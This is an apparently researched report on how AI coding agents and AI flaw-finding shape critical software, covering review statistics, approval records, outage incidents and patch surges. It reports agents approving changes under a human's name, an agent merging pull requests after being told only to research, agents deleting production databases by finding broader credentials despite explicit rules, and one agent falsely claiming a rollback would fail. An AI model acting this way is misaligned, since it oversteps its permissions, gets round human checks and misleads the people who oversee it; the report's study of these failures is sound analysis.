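A change is also reverted only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The operator with the wrong payment deadline would probably have written a patch, since other teams might already have built on the rule. If a hospital's access log misses some entries, it's possible that nobody will ever look for the change that caused the gaps. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Faros AI's figures, which may be of limited value, show bug counts up 9% among heavy users.

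The steady merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers will merge worse code. Neither rate measures influence, since a change can run perfectly for years and still contain a decision that nobody at the operator made.

### Changes to the program and its checks at once

Some pull requests change both an application and its infrastructure, the files that control how computers test, package and run it. An agent might change a margin formula and, in the same pull request, edit the list of tests that the formula has to pass. Passing those tests would then be poor evidence that the formula is correct, because the agent could have removed a test that the formula would fail.

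*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, October 2026) examined 26,999 merged pull requests from popular open-source projects in two datasets, all created in June and July 2025. Agents wrote about 24,400 of them. Only about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and deployment infrastructure together, but more than 70% of those changed the automated pipeline that builds and tests the code.

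The researchers paired each mixed change with an application-only change by the same agent, of similar size in a similar kind of project. In the larger dataset, with 687 pairs, the median mixed change took 16.60 hours to merge and the median application-only change took 3.47 hours, a gap of 13.13 hours. But the median difference within pairs was only about 50 minutes, so the delay was less general than that gap implies. In the smaller dataset, with 80 pairs, there was no significant delay.

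In the larger dataset, 43.1% of agents' mixed changes were merged without a review or comment from anyone other than the author, as were 56.2% in the smaller one. These merges typically took about half an hour or less. The figure for comparable changes by people, available only in the smaller dataset, was 19.0%. Agents' mixed changes, which alter the testing pipeline, received slightly more review than their ordinary ones in the larger dataset. In the smaller one they seem to have received less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

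Some of these merges may have been careful, since a change counts as uninspected even if the person who ran the agent read every line. To exclude project insiders who were merging their own work, Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at contributors with no permission to merge. Outsiders' own changes received a review 82.7% of the time, compared with 63.6% for agents' changes, and the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for size, tests and the project's popularity. Among more active repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found review rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but no consistent gap when it gave more weight to repositories with more contributors.

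The agents in Soualhi and Suleiman's sample are now more than a year old. A bank with a strict approval rule would have blocked many of these merges, but it would then have to work out what an approval means.

### What an approval stands for

Bashi AI, a London startup, builds software that analyzes borrowers' finances for credit funds. In *Who Approved This?*, the company's technical lead, Manji (2026), described how his team worked with Claude Code for twelve weeks.

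The three-person team required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main codebase. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges covered by this rule complied with it. But in 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it.

GitHub recorded each of the 71 as an ordinary approval by the lead. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which. An auditor who saw two names on a change would have concluded that two people had examined it.

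The other approvals came from two engineers, and these also varied in depth. One engineer used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff lists the lines a change adds or removes). Both engineers said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. Three people at one startup can't represent the industry, and the lead managed both engineers. Still, a regulated firm could easily end up with the same records.

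A reviewer may approve a change quickly and without comment because he trusts the agent, because he has forty more changes waiting, or because the change is fine. The customer-support company's records are evidence against simple over-trust. Its AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same authors, and were no less likely to get a human review. Review became thinner for all pull requests, whether or not AI wrote them, which looks more like a shortage of time.

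There is better evidence that AI reviews can misdirect people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-generated reviews. They found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The list of plausible small faults apparently drew their attention to the places the AI had already looked.

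### When another agent does the reviewing

Agents have become much better at reviewing code this year. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the rest. In February the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.7% of the bugs within its first five comments. By July, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%, for about $3 a change. An operator with 109 unread pull requests would have strong reason to use an agent reviewer.

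In the same results, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1% of the bugs (the 50% that people found, plus 64.2% of the other half). So the agent adds a great deal, though somewhat less than it would if its misses were unrelated to theirs, probably because some bugs are hard for everyone to find.

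Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from one large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in this code were visible in the changed lines, and more of them required knowledge of the rest of the system to find. Clearing and hospital software is probably more like this private code than like a popular open-source project.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a model overlooks its own mistakes more often than another model's. Many of the changes in the test date from before coding agents existed, so the reviewing model was mostly looking at other authors' work. There is good reason to expect some overlap between the mistakes a model makes and the ones it misses, since a model that misunderstands a rule when writing code may misunderstand it again when reviewing that code. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which reviewing agents accepted misleading descriptions of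 a change. When an agent writes both the code and the description, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the reviewer may take their agreement as a sign that the code is correct.

A customer may not be able to choose a different model to review code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's Code Review service selects its own models and reads code without building or running it. But it takes its instructions from the existing codebase rather than the pull request, so a proposed change can't alter the standards used to review it.

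Switching suppliers would fix only part of the problem. Any model given the rule "reject payments after 16:00" and code that compares the current time with 16:00 may find nothing wrong, because only the operations staff know that messages queue on busy days. Manji similarly argues that a person who checks only an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

### Is a coding agent just another compiler?

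One could reply that worrying about unread code is old-fashioned. Banks don't read the machine code their compilers produce, and they are right not to. If agents are the next tool of this kind, people should describe what they want, test the result and stop reading the code.

Compilers are much more predictable than coding agents. With the same source code, settings and version, a compiler normally produces a program that behaves the same way every time. An agent given the same request twice may use the time of arrival once and the time of processing the next. A supplier could reduce this variation, but a perfectly repeatable agent might make the same unwanted choice for every customer. Agents can also take steps that nobody requested, whereas a compiler run only to look for errors does not release the program. At Bashi AI, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action merged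 two pull requests.

Testing an AI coding agent also differs from testing a compiler. A programming language's definition specifies what a valid program should do, so a compiler's makers can check its output against that definition, and when one user reports a fault, they can fix it for everyone. An instruction to an agent such as "reject late payments" has no such definition. An operator can test the finished program, but someone must first decide what the right answers are, and a good result on one request is little evidence that the next will be good.

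The biggest difference between an agent and a compiler is how much the instruction leaves open. The manager's sentence about the 16:00 deadline doesn't specify which of three times counts, whether a payment at exactly 16:00 is late, or whether the sender should receive a notice. That means 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 different programs would fit the sentence, and the agent picks one. A compiler works from code in which someone has already made these choices. It still chooses how the machine will carry out the work, and some languages leave a few operations undefined, but it isn't supposed to decide whose payment gets rejected.

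An agent is more like a compiler when people leave fewer decisions to it. If the operations staff choose one of the twelve programs, write down the choice and supply the 15:58 test, they can reasonably care much less about how the agent wrote the code. The same is true when an agent translates an old system and the operator can run both versions on the same trades. But making these decisions takes time and knowledge of the business, and staff may lose that knowledge over the years if they stop practicing. An agent lets a manager skip that work and still get a program that runs, whereas a compiler would have returned an error if given the manager's sentence.

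## When AI agents can run changes as well as write them

A pull request lets an operator's staff reject an agent's work before it affects anyone. Some agents can also act directly because they hold credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program into another system). With the right credentials, an agent can change a live setting, rewrite a database or give another account access to it. The change may take effect within seconds, and nobody may look at it until the system has stopped and someone is trying to find out why.

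An administrator may set up credentials specifically for an agent. But an agent may also run on an engineer's computer and use the engineer's access, or find a key that someone left in a file. In those cases, it's possible that nobody decided what the agent should be able to do.

### What each permission allows, and what people can undo

| Permission | What the agent can do | What people can undo |
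|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at code, logs and records | Very little: staff can replace an exposed password but can't make a leaked record secret again |
| Propose | Open a pull request | Everything, by closing it |
| Merge | Add a change to the codebase | The code, by reverting it before release |
| Deploy | Put new code or settings into production | The old version, by a rollback, but not payments made or drugs given in the meantime |
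| Delete | Remove data, servers or backups | Only what survives in a copy the agent couldn't reach |

Giving an agent one permission can also give it others. If a pipeline releases every merged change automatically, permission to merge is also permission to deploy. An agent that can read a file of passwords may gain every permission those passwords carry, and one that can edit access rights may be able to give itself any it lacks.

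Backups make a deletion less harmful, but they are always somewhat out of date. Suppose a hospital backs up its database every six hours and doctors enter 200 drug orders an hour. If an agent deletes the database just before the next backup, technicians can restore everything except the last 6 × 200 = 1,200 orders. Staff would have to reconstruct those orders from paper notes, memory and the pharmacy's records while patients waited for their medicines. A clearing house could probably rebuild its missing trades from its members' records, but perhaps not before the day's payments were due.

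### The Kiro incident at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Engineers had let Kiro, the coding agent an Amazon executive also mentioned in connection with DTCC's cloud move, make changes to the live system.

The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to Landymore in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, those people said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the program runs. This can be a reasonable repair on a test system, where a clean rebuild may clear a fault and the delay does little harm. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

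Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Such a change normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't ask for it.

Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error". In its full statement, reprinted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and did not affect computing, storage or databases. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks for authorization first.

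Both accounts say that an engineer with too much access let an agent change a live system. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the claim that nobody had given a second approval. Amazon's account of the incident's size is persuasive, and even a senior employee quoted by the Financial Times called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

That employee spoke of at least two outages. In an early reply, Amazon referred to "both instances", but it later said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. The two replies are compatible if the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon or never reached AWS customers.

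Amazon's best argument is that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with the same role. That is true, because the role determined how much damage was possible, but it didn't determine which repair to attempt. An engineer working by hand would have had to think of deleting the environment, and might have stopped before doing it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is a weaker claim than having compared mistake rates with and without them and found no difference.

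The new review rule would probably have helped, although The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer. An operator that copies the rule should check that the peer is a person, because an agent at Bashi AI gave some approvals under a human's name.

### The March 2026 retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During the worst, which lasted about six hours, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector and that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

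Amazon's staff prepared a document about the outages for a meeting the following Tuesday, and the Financial Times saw two versions of it. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). That reference was removed before the meeting.

Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have.

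The deleted line could mean that Amazon hid an embarrassing finding, or that someone corrected a careless draft. Amazon's count of one covers only a single week's outages, while the draft described several months. An "AI-assisted change" can also include code that a person wrote on an agent's advice. So the draft and the public reply could both be accurate, and the public evidence doesn't show how many of the earlier incidents involved an agent.

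In the one case Amazon acknowledges, the AI tool apparently needed only permission to read, because a person with greater access acted on its advice. Limiting what an agent can do directly is therefore only a partial safeguard when staff trust its answers. The error originated in the wiki page, which was perhaps correct when written but which nobody had updated.

Press reports said junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied adding any new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools. However, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of its retail systems, had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to its most critical deployments.

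The friction was a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If this rule applied to everyone, whether or not they used AI, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial. It would also be better than a rule for AI-assisted changes alone, because engineers could avoid the narrower rule by not mentioning the agent. But the hypothetical team with 50 hours a week to review 100 changes would need 100 hours to give each change two half-hour reviews.

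### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, take payments and track vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's entire production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent did this with a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

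Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an agent whose credentials failed during a routine task. The agent searched local files for another way to get access, found a token with broad permissions and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company hadn't realized the token allowed such a deletion.

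The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that some of this account comes from the agent itself. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The missing database is much better evidence of what the agent did than this reply is. The reply is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's answer to such a question is new text, not a log of what happened.

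PocketOS's staff couldn't restore the deleted data themselves because the backups were on the same volume. Railway eventually recovered the data and added a delay to deletions. By then, rental companies had lost reservations, and some had customers at the counter whose bookings they couldn't find. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours, although that figure comes from an AI-generated summary.

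Rules in an agent's instructions gave PocketOS little protection, and a similar failure had happened nine months earlier on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. The agent was still technically able to make the change. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but his own posts, which LatestLY reproduces, show that the rollback did work. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

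Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Fortune (2025), it also added a planning-only mode for the agent. These protections are stronger than an instruction because an agent that misunderstands the request still can't reach the live data.

Newer models can make the same mistake if they have the access. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

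### Do agents make worse changes than people?

A collection of accidents involving agents can't show whether agents cause more damage than people do. Engineers deleted production databases long before coding agents existed, and a deletion by an employee rarely makes the news. A fair comparison would measure the damage agents and people cause when making similar changes.

The study that comes closest to covering agents that run changes as well as write them is *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026). Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe studied 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure as code, which consists of files describing the servers, networks, storage and access rights a system should have. A program such as Terraform reads the files and creates or changes the real resources to match, so a few edited lines can open a network to outsiders or replace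 a database. Before May 2025, agents opened or contributed to fewer than 100 of these pull requests per month. In May 2026, they opened or contributed to 8,057, about 23% of that month's total.

The researchers matched each Terraform change made by an agent with one that a person made to the same project within 90 days of it. In the 2,645 pairs of changes to AWS configurations, they looked for six "sustainability smells", signs that a configuration may waste resources or be poorly organized. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of their changes, and people did so in 10.3% of theirs.

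In 179 pairs, only the agent's change introduced a smell, and in 176, only the human's did. The ratio is about 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25. This is good evidence against a large difference in either direction, though the agents could still be somewhat better or worse. The type of work mattered far more than the author. Among pull requests that created new infrastructure, about 39% of the agents' and 40% of the humans' introduced a smell.

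On Microsoft's and Google's clouds the ratio was 1.27, which hints at a difference, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 1.69, so this could easily be chance. The agents' pull requests were about four times as long as the human ones, so reviewers have more to read even if each file is no worse.

The most common sign of a potential problem in the code was a missing shared record of what Terraform had already built. If that record exists only on one computer, another computer may not be able to identify which resources are in use. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a mistake of roughly this kind in the case of the engineer Alexey Grigorev. Because of a set-up error on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete, and Claude Code destroyed his live website and a database with years of course material. He recovered the data with help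 from AWS, and said he had removed his own safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

A smell is much less serious than an outage, and a quarter of the smells the researchers confirmed had a stated justification. The study's evidence on more dangerous changes is inconclusive. When developers submitted work that an agent had helped write, an estimated 14.2% of the pull requests broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of human ones. An estimated 4.5% of the agent-assisted pull requests made changes that might destroy stored data, compared with 8.5% of human ones. Neither difference is reliable, and the researchers checked their method on only three destructive changes.

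All of these changes were pull requests, which people could still reject. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the data without opening one. The study supports Amazon's view that agents aren't unusually careless in the configurations they write, but it can't show how they behave when they have access to production and a credential fails halfway through a task.

Survey figures on actual outages sound much worse. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey covered 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. Undo, which ran the survey in July and August 2026, sells debugging software and so benefits from worry about bugs.

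The 81% is a share of organizations, and it includes any company that had even one minor incident. Large companies have incidents regularly, and where agents help write much of the code, many of those incidents will involve an agent even if agents are as careful as people. A similar question about human-written code might well produce a higher figure. The leaders also estimate that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, which is more worrying for operators.

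### Who held the influence?

In the Kiro incident, the agent chose the repair, so it had some influence over what happened to Cost Explorer. The engineer could have watched it more closely or used a role with narrower permissions. But if the role was broader than expected, the engineer may not have known how much power the agent had.

Amazon's managers had more influence than either, because they could require a second approval for every engineer and every tool, and later did. They had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. This gave engineers a reason to use agents before the company had settled the safeguards, though it didn't require them to run agents on live systems. Calling the outage "user error" blames the person with the least power to change the rules, even if it may fairly describe the last mistake.

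The engineer who followed the outdated advice in March had the final say and could have checked the advice first. The AI tool's influence depended on how much the engineer trusted it. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. If that is common, agents could influence live systems through their advice even where they have no permission to change them.

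Much of the influence over PocketOS's software lay outside the company. Crane chose to use an agent near live data, but Railway had decided what a token could do and whether a deletion needed confirmation. When Railway added a delay to deletions, its other customers got more time to catch the same mistake, a change few of them could have negotiated on their own.

These agents' own influence was short-lived, partly because everyone noticed what they had done. A less noticeable change could last much longer. For example, an agent with permission to edit a rental company's database might raise every price by 1% while fixing a rounding error, and the company might not find out until a customer compared two receipts.

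## When AI flaw-finding decides what gets changed

An AI system can direct work on software it has no permission to edit. Suppose a model reads the code behind a hospital's patient portal and reports a flaw that lets outsiders open medical records. The hospital's staff will probably put other work aside to fix it, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw. People still write, approve and install the fix, but the report has largely determined what they work on that week and how long they have to test the fix.

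In 2026 these reports multiplied, and Microsoft's October security update fixed roughly eight times as many flaws as its October 2025 update. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) within six days, and many people blamed hurried security patches. The evidence supports that explanation for the NSA, is inconclusive for JPMorgan, and suggests other causes for Microsoft and air traffic control.

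### How a finding becomes a deadline

A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what it shouldn't, such as show a record without asking for a password. A model only needs to read the code or try out the running program to find a flaw. The people who maintain the software then confirm the flaw, write a patch and publish it.

Once a patch is public, attackers can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. An operator that waits to install the patch is therefore more exposed than it was before the release. The operator didn't choose the release date, and the faster attackers work, the less time it has to test the patch.

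PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had a security crisis in October 2026. The security firm Calif had used an AI model to help find a serious flaw in it that August. OpenAI's systems found the same flaw shortly afterwards, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that the security company Wiz independently found both of the flaws that PHP's developers eventually fixed. These teams all wanted to repair PHP, but if several of them could find the same flaws, attackers probably could too.

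The AI had a good deal of human help. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* explains that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said people had known about the flaws since at least 2024, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). Work on a repair had stalled because each proposed fix had drawbacks and the security team lacked resources. The AI findings seem to have mattered most by forcing a decision.

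The maintainers had planned a coordinated release, but the details leaked two days early and one company shipped its own patch ahead of the others. PHP's developers rushed out the official fix on October 21, and attackers were trying to exploit the flaws within hours. The NSA advised organizations to take vulnerable systems offline if they couldn't patch them promptly, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). The public websites of the Port of Rotterdam and many Dutch hospitals went offline. These sites don't move containers or hold patients' records, but their operators still had to drop other work that week because of a finding made elsewhere.

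### From Mythos to 1,400 fixes in a month

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* summarizes a white paper about the model by the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics and Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share security warnings. According to the white paper, the model found thousands of flaws before its release, some of them decades old, and people with little security training used it to produce working attacks overnight.

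Microsoft was among the companies with early access. It normally publishes its security fixes once a month, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, counts them. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) gives these counts:

| Month in 2026 | New flaws fixed in Microsoft's update |
|---|---|
| April | 163 |
| May | 138 |
| June | 208 |
| July | 621 |
| August | 398 |
| September | 972 |
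| October | 1,415 |

Other counts for October 2025 differ slightly. Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025) gives 170, a record at the time, while Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) gives 180. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws. The security company Qualys calculated that this was nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, a higher ratio than October's because Microsoft had fixed relatively few flaws in November 2025.

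Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the surge to Microsoft's use of AI in general, and particularly to its own scanning system, MDASH, so Mythos doesn't account for all of it. MDASH combines several models with more than a hundred specialized agents that look for suspicious code and check whether an attacker could use it. Most of the flaws were probably there already, so the counts don't show that Windows became eight times less safe in a year. Microsoft has now found and repaired them, which should make Windows safer for anyone who can keep up with the updates.

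If an operator's staff spent 15 minutes checking each fix, 170 fixes would take about 43 hours and 1,400 would take 350 hours, or nearly nine weeks of one person's full-time work every month. Few hospitals could match Bank of America, which has hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, according to a CNBC report cited by Forlini (2026) in *AI is driving a wave of system patches*.

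Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports figures from Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. He counted about 100,000 published flaws in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited. The true share must be somewhat higher, since victims don't detect or report every attack, and it might have been much higher if operators had patched less. Even so, most patches protect against attacks that never come, though an operator can't be sure in advance which ones it could skip.

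### How small risks add up

Every patch also has some chance of breaking the system it protects. Suppose, for illustration, that each patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking a critical service, such as a hospital's drug-ordering system. If the patches are independent, the chance that at least one of 170 breaks the service is about 16% (1 − 0.999^170).

| Patches in a month | Average number of breaks | Chance of at least one |
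|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 1,400 | 1.4 | 75% |

If an operator took the same care over each patch, it would go from about two bad months a year to nine. To hold the monthly risk at 16% with 1,400 patches, it would have to cut each patch's chance of breaking something to about one in 8,000, with much less time to spend on each.

Real patches aren't independent, which limits how far the 75% can be trusted. Microsoft delivers many fixes in one package, so an operator tests and installs far fewer than 1,400 separate items. If harmful fixes tend to arrive together, the average stays at 1.4 breaks, but more months pass without trouble and the bad months are worse. The operator also doesn't use every Microsoft product, and many fixes won't affect its critical services, but it receives patches from other vendors too.

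If one fix in a package stops the pharmacy system from starting, the hospital may have to remove the whole package and go without the other fixes until Microsoft repairs the package. Something similar happened in September, when Microsoft had to release an emergency patch for problems its updates had caused, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*.

### The flaws in Epic's record software

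Epic used Mythos to test how attackers might use freely available AI agents to reach confidential patient records. PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* reports that in certain configurations of MyChart, Epic's app for patients, someone could view records without the access appearing in the audit trail. In those configurations, checking the audit trail would not rule out a break-in.

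Epic didn't report any break-ins. Its tests also didn't establish whether an attacker could change records as well as read them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's biggest moves in 2026 so far* (2026). This matters because deleting an allergy from a record could kill the patient, and without an audit trail the hospital might never learn why the entry was missing.

The findings may have changed what Epic worked on for much of the autumn. Its founder and chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said the company had paused hundreds of projects and would continue the security work for about six more weeks. A day later, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026), a spokesperson said Epic's development schedule hadn't changed since the company presented it in August. Both statements could be true if Epic had already allowed for security work in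 August, or if the paused projects had no public release dates. But the spokesperson may also have been trying to calm customers waiting for new features.

Epic's managers kept control in that they chose to run the test and could have given its results a lower priority, but their customers had less choice. Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, told health systems to prepare for more frequent updates and faster patching. Some had already begun planning in the spring, while they were still asking for access to Mythos. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia said his organization was preparing staff for same-day patching. An executive at another health system pointed out that hospitals usually take longer to upgrade record software because doctors need it to stay available.

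### The outages of November 2026

On November 12, many people lost access to their Microsoft email for almost 24 hours because of a fix Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to email and other services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives the account of Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the product. The fix contained a defect that could freeze a server under certain loads, but it caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones.

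About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic to the gateway that handled email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also offline for an unrelated reason. When servers began to freeze, the system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, and those froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. The normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers had to prepare a new update and restart the servers in groups.

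Microsoft's later incident report ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Lamanna called the July change a fix but didn't describe it as a security patch. Microsoft had rolled it out worldwide over several weeks, so it wasn't rushed either.

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. KSL reports that radio and radar feeds had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct planes between airports. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the preliminary investigation results that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a House subcommittee on December 1.

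A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21 and failed. He tried again on November 13, not realizing that a fault in the main fiber-optic line kept the device from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through. The resulting configuration sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line that spread across the network.

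The companies disagree about who was at fault for the outage. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two kinds of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber. According to AVweb, the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise had said the week before L3Harris announced this that the Juniper device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on. These explanations all concern network equipment and how people installed it, and none involves an AI-driven patch. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the device's software, but only to prevent another outage.

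On November 16, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble reaching their accounts and completing payments. Customers of other banks also had problems when dealing with Chase. The bank blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*. Transactions were posting normally by that evening.

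An FBI official traced the outage to software the bank had rolled out earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Neither the bank's statement nor the official's account specified whether the release contained security patches, new features or both. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the bank, called the outage "an isolated incident".

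On November 17, the NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, went down. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that staff had been installing a patch for the PHP flaws and that some systems hadn't restarted as expected, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026), citing NBC News and Fox News, reports that the network was still at least partly down two days later.

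This is the best-supported case of a patch for AI-found flaws causing an outage, because a named official with authority over the agency described the patch. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, since the patch may have brought down a network that was already failing. Kiss 104 FM's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) reports that one source told the New York Times the network had been unstable for weeks.

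### What officials and unnamed sources told Congress

The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress in private talks that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems and caused the US outages. The report cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Next Web, which relayed it in *Banks and the NSA reportedly blame US outages on patches* (Stanciuc, 2026), hadn't verified it.

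A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, separately told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner himself was more cautious. In a statement carried in Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*, he said that investigators still needed to find out what happened, but that the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems.

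The unnamed sources provide some evidence in the JPMorgan case, because bank executives would know what their own releases contained. But they also had a motive to give this explanation, since a bank that broke its payment system while hurrying to protect customers looks better than one that shipped a bug. The claim is too broad if it covers the whole week, because the FAA's later findings point to a failed installation.

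Clayton told a House committee that there was no indication the outages were related. He also said that people were patching old systems and that some weren't coming back properly. Both statements can be true, because several operators can hurry for the same reason and then make unrelated mistakes. Such mistakes would be harder to prevent than a common-cause failure, because no single repair would fix them all.

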